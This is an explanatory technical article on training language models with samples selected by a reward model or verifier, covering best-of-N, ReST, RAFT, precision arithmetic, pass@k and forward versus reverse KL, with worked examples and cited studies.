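# Training a generator on samples chosen by a reward model: when it improves the model

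## How a model is trained on samples that a scorer selects

Training on selected samples is a way to improve a large language model after its initial training on text. Developers have the model write several answers to the same prompt, score them with a second program, and train the model on the answers with the highest scores. This works because the model draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random, using probabilities it assigns to every possible next token, so ten runs on one prompt can give ten different answers, some better than others. Researchers usually call the method rejection sampling or rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, ranks it among the most widely used and least documented methods in the field.

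### The loop and its parts

One pass through these five steps makes a round:

1. The developer collects prompts, often ones that already served in earlier fine-tuning.
2. The generator, which is the language model under training, writes N answers to each prompt. Meta's researchers typically drew 10 to 30 for *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).
3. A scorer rates every answer.
4. A selection rule keeps some answers and drops the rest.
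5. The developer trains the generator on what remains, and may then return to step 2 with the updated generator.

The usual scorer is a reward model: a language model with an extra output layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number. It learns from comparisons. Human raters, or another AI, look at two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developer then fits the reward model to those marks with the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts two scores r into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

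P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

An answer has a 50% chance of being preferred when the two scores are equal, 73% when its score is 1 higher, and 95% when its score is 3 higher. For each pair the raters marked, the training loss is −log P(preferred answer wins), so training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt would leave the loss unchanged. A score of 2.1 therefore has no meaning by itself, and the comparisons alone do not put the scores for different prompts on one scale.

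When answers can be checked, a verifier can replace the reward model. A verifier only accepts or rejects an answer, for example by running a program against unit tests or comparing the last number in a solution with the known answer. True quality is whatever the developer wants from an answer, and both scorers only approximate it. A reward model estimates what raters would prefer, and a verifier that checks only the final number will accept a nonsensical solution that reached the right number by luck. Because true quality is hard to measure at scale, experimenters often use a stronger reward model as the "gold" standard and treat its scores as true quality.

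Samples are on-policy when they come from the generator being trained (called the "policy" in reinforcement learning) and off-policy when they come from another model or an older dataset. A round begins with on-policy samples, but they become increasingly off-policy because each training step changes the generator and not the samples. For this reason, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) classifies sampling once from the starting model as an offline method.

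### One prompt through one round

Take an invented case. Pens cost £2 for three, and the prompt asks what twelve pens cost. The generator writes four answers.

| Answer | Reward model's score | Verifier (known answer: £8) |
|---|---|---|
| A. Twelve pens make four packs of three, and 4 × £2 = £8. | 2.1 | accepts |
| B. £8. | 0.9 | accepts |
| C. One pen costs about 67p, so twelve cost £8.04. | 1.3 | rejects |
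| D. 12 × £2 = £24. | −0.7 | rejects |

Under best-of-N selection, the developer keeps A and fine-tunes the generator on the prompt followed by A. The loss is the same as for a human-written example, so training raises the probability of each token in A. For a preference pair, the developer keeps A as the preferred sample and D as the dispreferred one, then trains with a loss such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises A's probability relative to D's. With the verifier, the developer adds both A and B to the training set. The developer can also select samples by a cut-off score, and a cut-off of 1.0 selects A and C.

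C is wrong, but the reward model scores it above B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 0.4 means a predicted 60% probability that raters would prefer C. The selection rule determines whether this mistake does any harm. Best-of-four drops both B and C, as does pairing the best sample with the worst, so the generator never trains on the error under either rule, but the cut-off keeps C and the generator trains on it.

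A real round covers thousands of prompts, so the selection rule also determines which prompts the generator learns from. Lambert works through an example with five prompts and four scored answers to each. Keeping the best answer to each prompt gives one training example per prompt. Keeping the five highest-scoring answers overall gives two examples from the third prompt (0.9 and 0.7) and none from the fifth, whose best answer scored 0.6. Selecting with a verifier also skews the training set toward problems the generator already solves easily. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) drew 192 answers to each of 100 counting problems, 34 of them hard, and kept every distinct correct answer. Of the 7,961 answers kept, 595 were for hard problems.

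### Why a model can learn from its own output

It sounds circular to train a model on text it wrote itself, and without the selection step it would be. Suppose the developer trained on every answer, unfiltered. Training pushes up the probability of each sampled answer, and the generator samples each answer exactly as often as its current probabilities dictate. Those probabilities have to add up to one, so on average the pushes cancel. With π(y) for the probability of answer y, and ∇ for the direction in which training moves the model's parameters, the average push is

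Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0

Selection multiplies each sample's term in the gradient by 1 if the sample is kept and 0 if it is dropped. The terms no longer cancel, so training moves probability from the dropped answers to the kept ones. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes its filter as an approximate reinforcement-learning gradient with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

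Any new information in a round therefore comes from the scorer's choices. Each accept-or-reject decision provides at most one bit, but *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that these decisions can still improve a model considerably. The researchers trained a small image model on 500 pictures of handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. When a verifier filtered the output, the digits became sharp enough to be visually comparable to those from a model trained on all 60,000 pictures in the dataset. Without a verifier, the digits degraded badly and lost their variety. In this scheme, the verifier is external, either a human or a better model, and the retraining rounds transfer its knowledge to the generator.

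The cancellation holds only on average and only at the first training step. Real runs make many passes over a finite batch, and unfiltered training can then make the model worse. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) reports a test on two versions of the language model GLM-4.6, each trained on 1,181 records of attempted tasks. Without the filter, the average score over five benchmarks fell from 0.405 to 0.205. With it, the average rose to 0.421. The result is better evidence that bad samples hurt than that good ones help, because the filtered version gained only 0.016 over the untouched model. All of that gain came from one benchmark, and the average of the other four fell slightly.

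As a more informative control, Lambert recommends training a second copy of the model on answers chosen at random from the same pool. If the copy trained on the reward model's selections does no better than this one, either the reward model or the pool provided no useful signal.

### How it differs from online reinforcement learning and from distillation

Online reinforcement learning also samples, scores and trains, but it does so continuously. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common variety, the generator writes a small group of answers to a prompt. Each answer's weight is its score minus the group's average, divided by the spread of the scores. A training step immediately raises the probability of answers that scored above the average and lowers the probability of those below it. The updated generator writes the next group.

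Developers often add a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained generator's output distribution has moved from the starting generator's. The divergence is zero when both generators assign the same probability to every answer, and it grows as the trained generator favours answers that the starting one would almost never have written. Plain fine-tuning on selected samples has no such penalty. It limits this movement only weakly, by training entirely on examples that the starting generator wrote.

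Meta's researchers pointed out in *Llama 2* (2023) that more rounds bring selection closer to online training. Chaudhry measured the gap between the two methods on the synthetic counting task, using the same 4-billion-parameter model, prompts and verifier for both. The selection runs drew their samples once, from the starting model. GRPO, the online method, drew new samples at each of 300 steps and also learned from the wrong answers. When trained on prompts that the starting model sometimes solved, the model reached 77.8% on held-out problems with GRPO and 66.9% with a single round of selection, which is no improvement on the starting model's 67.3%.

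Three rounds of selection reached 70.1%, which closed about 30% of the gap. The experiment does not show how much of the remaining gap comes from the wrong answers and how much from the fresher samples. GRPO also had a larger sampling budget in that comparison, but this can hardly explain its lead, since it stayed 8 to 9 points ahead on two other prompt sets where the budgets were equal. The experiment covers only one narrow task with an exact verifier, so it does not test a learned reward model.

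Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's output, can look even more like the loop. *Marathoner* (2026) used Kimi K3, a large model, to attempt 53,000 tasks under three different agent programs. It discarded every attempt that failed a unit test and trained the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B on the remaining 40,820. The steps are the same as above, except that the trained model did not write the samples. In the loop, the generator could already write every answer in its training set. A teacher can supply solutions that the small model might never have produced, so a gain from distillation may come more from the teacher than from the filter.

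### Where the loop came from and how developers use it now

Zelikman and colleagues modelled STaR on expert iteration, an older technique in which an apprentice program learns by imitating a slower expert. They had a 6-billion-parameter model write out its reasoning on questions with known answers, kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, retrained the original model on it, and repeated this until performance levelled off. In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) selected samples with a learned reward model instead of known answers, and raised the cut-off for keeping them as training went on. They applied the loop to machine translation, where it scored higher than an online method according to the same reward model. In the same year, Meta used the loop to train Llama 2 as a chat assistant, relying on selection alone for the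 early versions and later training further with an online method.

Iterative DPO followed in 2023 and 2024. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) traces it to two groups that ran DPO on fresh samples from the current model instead of a fixed dataset. A typical version, described in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024), draws eight answers per prompt and pairs the highest-scored answer with the lowest-scored. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) replaced the separate scorer by having the generator score its own answers.

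This method is still widely used. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, calls STaR's sample-filter-train cycle the backbone of self-training for reasoning. In the large published pipelines of 2026, however, the cycle tends to be one stage among several. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a model that works with images and text, places it between two stages of reinforcement learning. The model from the first stage writes four answers per query, a verifiable reward filters them, and a clean earlier checkpoint is trained on the answers that pass before entering the second stage. *GLM-5* (2026) describes using rejection sampling to build data for logic, coding and agent tasks before reinforcement learning.

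Other parts of the pipeline are changing faster. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaced a mixed reinforcement-learning stage with on-policy distillation, in which the student model generates the answers and teacher models supply target probabilities for each token.

All of these pipelines depend on the scorer, but a more accurate scorer does not always change what the generator trains on. In the pen example, a reward model that learned to rank B above C would be more accurate, yet best-of-four selection would still choose the same answer for training. This gives some reason to doubt the claim in Llama 2 that, all else being equal, a better reward model translates directly into a better chat model. When does training on selected samples improve the generator, and does a more accurate reward model improve it further?

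## What selection can add, and where its limit lies

The training step is meant to make the generator write more answers like the selected ones, so the possible gain depends first on how much better those answers are than the pool they were chosen from. This difference can be calculated with simple arithmetic before training.

### Filtering with a verifier

Take one prompt, and let p be the share of the generator's answers to it that are good. Two rates describe the verifier. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good answers it accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad answers it accepts. Accepted good answers make up p × TPR of the pool, and accepted bad answers make up (1 − p) × FPR. The precision of the selected set, meaning the share of accepted answers that are in fact good, is then

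precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

Suppose 20 of 100 answers are good (p = 0.2), and the verifier accepts 80% of good answers (TPR = 0.8) and 20% of bad ones (FPR = 0.2). It keeps 16 good answers and 16 bad ones, so its precision is 0.5. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) defines the verifier gain as precision minus the generator's own accuracy, which here is 30 percentage points. In experiments on code, *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) identifies precision as the filter property that determines how well training works.

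For a given p, precision depends only on the ratio of the two rates. A stricter verifier with a TPR of 0.4 and an FPR of 0.1 also reaches 0.5, though it keeps half as many answers. When the two rates are equal, precision equals p, so filtering brings no gain. Such a filter discards answers regardless of quality, and training on the rest is like training on unfiltered output, where the updates cancel on average.

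*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) tested that cancellation by retraining a language model on its own answers and tracking its entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities. Entropy fell round after round with a standard recipe, which made two passes over the data and never sampled the least likely tokens. Excluding those tokens is a mild form of selection. With one pass over exact samples, entropy stayed flat, at 0.292 in round 0 and 0.296 in round 4.

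The same verifier helps more on some prompts than on others. At p = 0.8 it raises the share of good answers to 94%, a gain of 14 points. At p = 0.01 it raises the share to only 3.9%, because out of 100 answers it accepts a fifth of the 99 bad ones, and these far outnumber the single good one. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports this problem on maths questions. Drawing more samples produced correct solutions to more problems, but common selection methods, including a reward model, did not always improve as much.

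The formula also has to hold for each prompt separately. Suppose the generator gets an easy prompt right 90% of the time and a hard one right 10% of the time. A scorer that accepts every answer to the easy prompt and none to the hard one raises the precision of the combined set from 50% to 90%, but it never separates good answers from bad answers to the same prompt. The training updates from the easy prompt's answers cancel out, and the hard prompt contributes no training data.

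### Keeping the best of N

A reward model ranks answers, and best-of-N keeps the one at the top. For any answer y, let F(y) be the probability that a fresh sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. All N samples score no higher than y with probability F(y)^N, and all of them score strictly lower with probability F⁻(y)^N. If no two different answers tie, the difference is the probability that selection keeps y:

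P(keep y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

In the pen example, the reward model ranked the answers in the order A, C, B, D, although B is correct and C is wrong. Suppose the generator writes each answer a quarter of the time.

| Answer | Before selection | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 25% | 68.4% | 99.0% |
| C (wrong) | 25% | 25.4% | 1.0% |
| B (correct) | 25% | 5.9% | under 0.1% |
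| D (wrong) | 25% | 0.4% | under 0.1% |

Ranking C above B matters only when A is missing, which happens in 32% of batches of four. With this error, best-of-four keeps a correct answer 74% of the time, compared with 94% when the reward model ranks B above C. At N = 16, the difference is one percentage point. The harm from a ranking error therefore depends on N and on how often the generator writes an answer that ranks above both of the misranked ones.

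Best-of-N also cannot make an answer more than N times as likely as it was originally. It can select an answer only if the generator samples it, and the chance of that happening at least once in N tries is at most N times the answer's original probability. If the generator writes an answer once in 10,000 tries, that answer can make up at most 16 in 10,000 of the selected answers at N = 16, however good the scorer is.

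A formula common in the literature puts the KL divergence between the best-of-N distribution and the generator's own at

log N − (N − 1)/N

with the natural logarithm. This comes to 1.20 for N = 8 and 1.84 for N = 16. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, proved that the expression is an upper bound and not, as earlier work had claimed, the exact value. If a generator has only two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The bound is nearly exact when the N samples are unlikely to repeat, as with long answers.

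The expression does not depend on the quality of the answers. For long answers, a reward model whose scores had no relation to true quality would move the distribution about as far as a perfect one. Beirami and colleagues also showed that a best-of-N answer beats an ordinary sample at most N/(N + 1) of the time, or 89% for N = 8. Here a win means a higher score from the same reward model that selected the answer, so this figure does not measure true quality either.

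### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define a similar measure that covers any scorer, including one that gives marks instead of verdicts. Their generation-verification gap is the average true quality of the answers after selection, minus the average before it:

gap = J(selected answers) − J(all answers)

In the first example, the gap is again 30 points. Training should improve the generator by at least the gap, minus any quality it loses in imitating the selected answers. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides each prompt's gap by the room left for improvement. In this example, the relative gap is 30 out of 80 points, or 37.5%.

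They measured the gap on models straight from pretraining, mostly with each model scoring its own output. For every prompt, a model wrote 128 answers and verified each one once. They compared several verification methods. One used the probability the model assigned to the word "Correct". Another had the model reason before giving a mark out of ten or a yes-or-no verdict. A third compared answers head to head in a knockout tournament.

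On two sets of maths problems, the smallest models had a gap of zero or less with nearly every method, even though they solved some of the problems. When models marked answers out of ten, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute. When one model checked another's answers, a stronger verifier widened the gap and a stronger generator narrowed it. The researchers attributed this to stronger models making errors that are harder to detect. Combining checks could also widen the gap. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2, the gap was 5.3 points using the probability of "Correct" and 2.8 using the mark out of ten, but 7.7 when only answers that passed both checks were kept.

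Song and colleagues then trained some models on their selections, and after one round two of the models had improved by more than the gap. The excess came from formatting, because the models had learned during fine-tuning to put the answer where the grading program looked for it. A benchmark gain can therefore overstate what selection added.

Some tasks had almost no gap. On 288 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, the three smaller versions of Qwen2 had gaps within 0.1 points of zero, even though checking a finished grid is much easier than filling one in. The 72-billion-parameter version solved 8.8%, and checking its own answers added 17 points. The researchers suspect that most models saw maths being checked during pretraining, but not Sudoku. If so, it matters little that a task is easy to check in principle when the model has not learned to check it.

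Results were more uniform on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. The gap stayed below one point at every model size, even though Qwen2's accuracy reached 41% at the largest. The proposed explanation is that a model either learned a fact in training or did not, so checking an answer adds little information.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, fine-tuned eight models on sentences stating 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it, but this gap usually closed with further exposure to the facts. Further training on unrelated facts reopened it, because recall collapsed while recognition declined more slowly. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern, with no gap for well-covered recent facts but one that never fully closed for lottery numbers.

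A trivia benchmark mixes facts at all these stages, so the average gap could be near zero even if there is a real gap on half-learned facts. But the experiment does not show that selection would exploit that gap, because Davidson and colleagues mainly had the models judge answers that the researchers supplied, and a model may find its own wrong answers harder to reject. Recognition also failed when the researchers replaced a fact with a new version. The models stated the new answer but accepted both the new and old answers as correct, and a scorer that accepts both cannot select between them.

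### Three conditions for a gain

Selection can improve the answers to a prompt only if the samples differ in quality, some are good, and the scorer can distinguish the good ones from the rest.

The first condition limits how much a better scorer can help. *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) gives an exact expression for a scorer that picks one answer from each pair. Let q be the share of pairs in which exactly one answer is adequate. Replacing the scorer changes the share of adequate picks by q times the change in accuracy on those pairs, so if q is zero, no scorer can change the result. If q is 0.2, raising that accuracy from 70% to 90% adds only 4 percentage points to the share of adequate picks.

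Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, measured how much selection can add. A 4-billion-parameter model had to infer a small text-editing program from two examples, and an interpreter discarded every candidate that failed either example. A learned scorer then chose among the remaining programs. On 200 tasks, the scorer picked a correct program 18 more times than a simple choice among the same programs did. All 18 came from the 45 tasks where the remaining programs differed on hidden examples.

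The second condition is coverage, meaning that at least one of the sampled answers must be good. If each answer is good with probability p, the chance that at least one of N is good is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.01, this is 15% with 16 answers and 72% with 128. On a pass-or-fail task, answers that differ in quality must include a good one, so meeting the first condition also meets the second. On a graded task, the answers can differ in quality and still all be poor, in which case selection keeps the least poor.

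The third condition can fail even when the first two hold. For example, the small models solved some maths problems but could not pick out their correct solutions. Drawing more samples improves coverage but does not make a scorer better at recognising correct solutions.

### More reliable, or more able?

When the conditions hold, selection makes the generator produce good answers more often. Researchers disagree about whether it can also teach the generator to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

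Researchers usually study what selection can add by measuring pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. For a single problem that the model solves with probability p per sample, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the benchmark score is the average over all problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. At large k, pass@k approximates the share of problems the model can solve given enough attempts.

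Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@64. Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 5% of the time. Averaged over the two problems, its pass@1 is 17.5% and its pass@64 is 98%. If training changes the two rates to 90% and zero, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@64 drops to 50%. On a graph of pass@k against k, the trained model's curve starts higher, but the original model's curve crosses above it as k grows.

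In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) developed the theory behind the view that selection only makes existing abilities more reliable. They consider a model that scores its own answers with no outside feedback. This cannot create information that the model lacks, but it can still help. A model can easily compute the probability of a complete answer but may have trouble finding the most probable one. Sampling many answers, keeping the most probable and training on it makes that answer easier to produce. They call this sharpening. The search through many samples then happens during a single period of training instead of every time the model is used.

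They measure coverage with a coefficient, the average over prompts of 1/π(y*), where π(y*) is the starting model's probability of writing its own most probable answer. If that probability is 2% on every prompt, the coefficient is 50. They proved that, in the worst case, any method that only samples from the starting model and evaluates those samples needs at least proportionally as many samples as this coefficient. Imitating the best of N samples comes close to that minimum.

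In one set of experiments, models usually wrote at least one correct answer in 50 tries. The trained version of Phi-3.5-Mini beat the original's greedy output, which takes the most likely token at every step, by 19% on harder maths problems and by 2% on grade-school ones. Those figures come from the best checkpoint of each training run, so they probably overstate the method's benefit.

An external scorer's verdicts can contain knowledge that the generator lacks, which weakens the argument from information. The limit from coverage remains, because the scorer can choose only among answers that the generator wrote. Strozzi tested this by training the text-editing model for two rounds on its own programs, with an exact check on each program.

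| Tasks | Pass@8, starting model | Pass@8, trained model | Pass@64, starting model | Pass@64, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 46.0% | 53.0% | 68.0% | 61.5% |
| Hard | 38.0% | 46.0% | 57.5% | 52.5% |

The trained model did better than the starting model with eight attempts. With 64 attempts it did worse, in all four independent training runs and on both sets of tasks. Wrong programs never entered the training data, so learning from errors does not explain the loss. A drop in the variety of the training data does not explain it either, because the number of distinct correct programs per solved task rose from 2.79 to 4.05. Strozzi attributes the loss to fine-tuning, which concentrates probability on the most common solutions even when the training set is varied. The experiment covers one small model and one artificial task, and its verifier gave no reward for exploration. A learned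 reward model might behave differently.

Other experiments on selected samples had similar results. *Phantom Gains* (2026) describes its result as a replication of Strozzi's in a different domain. Song and colleagues found that repeated rounds of training raised pass@k at small k and lowered it at large k.

In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train models on logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. Each model judged its own answers to form the preference pairs. Pass@1 rose while pass@32 hardly changed, so there was no such loss, but no expansion either. The researchers interpreted this as support for sharpening.

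The comparison with exact labels shows that label quality limited the improvement, as well as coverage. One round with self-generated labels raised the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B from 31.0% to 40.7%, while the same procedure with exact labels raised it to 46.6%. The model wrote the candidate answers itself in both cases, so its samples contained more useful signal than it extracted by judging them itself.

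The same experiment suggests that selection might still extend ability, because the trained network generalised from easy prompts to hard ones. The N-fold ceiling applies to the selected answers for a given prompt, but not to the trained network's performance on other prompts. Gemma trained only on puzzles with two or three characters, yet its accuracy on puzzles with six to eight rose from 10.3% to 17.5%. However, pass@32 was flat overall, so there is no sign that the model gained many problems it could not have solved before with more attempts.

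The best evidence that selection can extend what a model can solve comes from online reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model on its own freshly sampled answers, scored by an exact verifier. The results with GRPO followed the familiar pattern, with pass@1 on 500 maths problems rising from 64.5% to 77.5% and pass@256 falling from 96.2% to 93.0%. But some problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary online training. A larger number of previously solvable problems dropped out, so the gains did not show in the average.

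A model that fails a problem in all 256 attempts may still be able to solve it. If it succeeds once in 1,000 tries on average, it will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time. Strozzi raises this objection to similar claims about ProRL, a long-running online method reported to solve problems that its starting model never could. In the text-editing experiment, every category with an apparent success rate of zero had too few tasks to show that the true rate was zero. Chen and colleagues did check their result against sampling noise, and their second result does not depend on tracking individual problems. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight current samples were wrong, its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the starting model's.

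Other online results are mixed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) found that ordinary training raised pass@256 in some cases and lowered it in others, with a slight average loss, while a curriculum built around problems at the edge of the model's ability raised it. In *Of Chains and Gains* (2026), models trained to rate image quality outperformed their starting models at every number of samples, although part of their single-sample advantage disappeared when the starting models' ratings were averaged over several samples. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the starting model rarely solves. On these problems, training can lock the model into a wrong approach before a correct solution appears in the samples.

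These results show that a model can sometimes learn to solve new problems by training on its own output, but the most direct demonstration does not apply to training on selected samples. When all eight answers to a problem were wrong, Chen and colleagues could still lower the probability of those answers and so shift probability towards untried ones. With selection, if the verifier rejects all eight, there is no correct answer to imitate and no preferred answer to pair with a rejected one. Training on selected samples can then help with that problem only indirectly, through what the generator learns from other prompts.

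## Imitating the preferred samples

The simplest way to train on selected samples is to discard the rejected ones and fine-tune the generator on the rest, as if a human had written them. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the generator gives answer y to prompt x. Training then minimises

L = −Σ log π(y | x)

where the sum runs over the accepted answers. The scorer's rating appears nowhere in the formula, and an answer that barely passed counts as much as the best one.

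### Imitation as a policy gradient

Give every accepted answer a reward r of 1 and every rejected answer a reward of 0. The generator's average reward on a prompt is then its acceptance rate, p = Σ π(y | x) r(y). The parameters should move in the direction that raises p fastest, which is

∇p = Σ r(y) ∇π(y | x) = average of r(y) ∇log π(y | x) over the generator's own samples

This is the policy gradient, the basic update of reinforcement learning. Rejected answers contribute nothing to it, so it equals the update from the imitation loss up to a constant factor.

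The match is exact only at the first training step, when the samples are fully on-policy. After that, a true policy gradient would multiply each answer's term by the ratio of its new probability to its old one to correct for the change in the generator. Plain imitation omits this correction, so Gulcehre and colleagues compare their filtered update to an online policy gradient only at the beginning of training.

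The number of accepted answers a developer keeps per prompt also changes the objective. If the developer keeps them all, a prompt with a 90% acceptance rate supplies nine times as many examples as one with 10%, and training raises the average acceptance rate p. If the developer keeps one per prompt, the average update for a prompt is ∇p/p, which equals ∇log p. Going from 1% to 2% on a hard prompt then counts as much as going from 45% to 90% on an easier one.

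### The expectation-maximization reading

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, reached log p by another route. They derived their method, ReST-EM, from expectation-maximization, a statistical procedure for fitting a model when part of the data is unobserved. Here the unobserved part is what a good answer looks like. Let q be any distribution that puts all its probability on accepted answers. With a verifier that only accepts or rejects, their bound becomes

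log p ≥ −KL(q ‖ π)

and the procedure alternates between two steps:

1. In the expectation step, the generator stays fixed and q changes to make the right-hand side as large as possible. The best q is the generator's own distribution restricted to accepted answers. Sampling and then filtering draws from exactly this distribution, and the two sides of the bound become equal.
2. In the maximization step, q stays fixed and the generator learns to imitate it, which raises the right-hand side. Since log p can never be below that bound, it rises at least as far.

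With unlimited samples and a perfect fit, a round therefore cannot lower the average of log p on the training prompts. This guarantee does not extend to new prompts. Also, p is the rate at which the verifier accepts answers, which differs from true quality if the verifier makes mistakes.

### ReST, ReST-EM and RAFT

The best-known versions of the method differ mainly in where the cut-off lies and which copy of the generator they train.

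In the "Grow" step of ReST, the translation method of Gulcehre and colleagues, the generator writes many translations of each sentence and a reward model scores them. The original human translations stay in the pool to keep the generator from drifting too far. Several "Improve" steps follow, each of which fine-tunes the generator on the translations that score above a cut-off. On a scale from 0 to 1, the cut-off rises from 0.7 to 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and finally 0.99, leaving fewer but better examples each time. Small datasets are easy to overfit, so each step continues from the previous model at a lower learning rate. Sampling takes the most compute, and reusing one pool for several Improve steps reduces how often it is needed. Gulcehre and colleagues also tried several losses from offline reinforcement learning, but imitation gave the highest scores.

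ReST-EM drops the human-written answers and uses a verifier, so it has no cut-off to raise. It also restarts from the original base model in every round and carries over only the samples, which limits drift and overfitting to the task.

Singh and colleagues tested this method in 2023 on Google's PaLM 2 models. The generator wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition maths problems from the MATH dataset, and they kept at most ten correct solutions per problem. This cap shifts weight towards hard problems. A problem with a 90% success rate supplies 10 examples instead of about 29, while one with a 10% success rate still supplies about 3. Accuracy on the MATH test set rose by about 6 percentage points for both a small and a large model. The large model reached 41.9% after three rounds, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many solutions per problem. Models trained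 on a separate set of programming problems also improved on HumanEval, a standard coding test, although most of that gain came in the first round and further rounds reduced it.

The generator trained on its own correct solutions also outperformed the one trained on human-written solutions, in a comparison that used about 5,000 problems with one solution to each.

RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) works in smaller steps. It samples several answers to each prompt in a batch, fine-tunes the generator on the highest-scoring one, and uses the updated generator for the next batch. Its samples therefore come from a more recent version of the generator than those in ReST or ReST-EM, and it comes closest to online reinforcement learning.

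### Forward and reverse KL

*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) shows that, with an exact verifier, imitation and reinforcement learning have the same target. This target is the original generator conditioned on the answer being correct, which removes wrong answers and leaves the correct ones in their original proportions. The two methods differ in the order of the arguments to the KL divergence, which is not symmetric. Imitation minimises the forward divergence, KL(target ‖ generator), while reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty minimises the reverse divergence, KL(generator ‖ target).

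If the generator could match the target exactly, the order would make no difference. As an invented example, suppose it cannot, and training must produce one of two imperfect models. The target gives wrong answers a tiny probability, which keeps the reverse divergence finite.

| | Correct answer A | Correct answer B | Wrong answers | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 49.95% | 49.95% | 0.1% | | |
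| Broad model | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| Narrow model | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |

The forward divergence is lower for the broad model, because it penalises the narrow model more for almost never giving answer B than it penalises the broad model for its wrong answers. The reverse divergence is lower for the narrow model, because it heavily penalises answers that the target almost never gives. In theory, imitation should therefore preserve more variety and allow more mistakes.

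Experiments support this only in part. Singh and colleagues found that ReST-EM raised pass@k at every k they tried, usually most at k = 1. But Strozzi's text-editing model did worse at 64 attempts after imitating only correct programs. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, also found a decline with Gemma 2B, a small Google model. It solved 60% of their maths test problems within 32 attempts before training, and 55% after imitating its own correct solutions.

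The weighting of prompts may explain part of that loss. One online method that Chow and colleagues tested also learns only from correct answers, but gives almost all the weight to problems the model usually fails. With 16 samples per problem, a problem the model fails half the time gets a weight of 0.0002, and one it fails 90% of the time gets 0.40. With this method, the share of problems solved within 32 attempts stayed at 60%.

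### Distilling best-of-N

With a reward model in place of a verifier, the natural target is the best-of-N distribution, the one that selection itself produces. Fine-tuning on best-of-N picks already minimises the forward divergence to this target. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, added the reverse divergence, which requires a formula for the target. For long answers that hardly ever repeat, the probability that best-of-N returns y is close to

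N × π(y) × F(y)^(N−1)

where F(y) is, as before, the chance that a fresh sample scores no higher than y. Taking logarithms shows that minimising the reverse divergence is the same as reinforcement learning with log F(y) as the reward and a KL penalty of strength 1/(N − 1). Choosing N therefore sets how far the generator may move from its starting point.

This reward depends only on an answer's rank among the generator's own samples, so stretching the scale of the reward model's scores doesn't change it. The reward is −0.69 for a median answer, −0.01 for one at the 99th percentile and −4.6 for one at the 1st. The generator therefore gains far more from avoiding its worst answers than from improving on good ones. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that both features make the method harder to exploit.

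On a summarisation task with N = 8, minimising forward divergence alone, which is plain imitation, raised the rank of the generator's summaries least. Minimising an equal mix of forward and reverse divergence raised rank about as much as minimising reverse divergence alone, and reduced both divergences.

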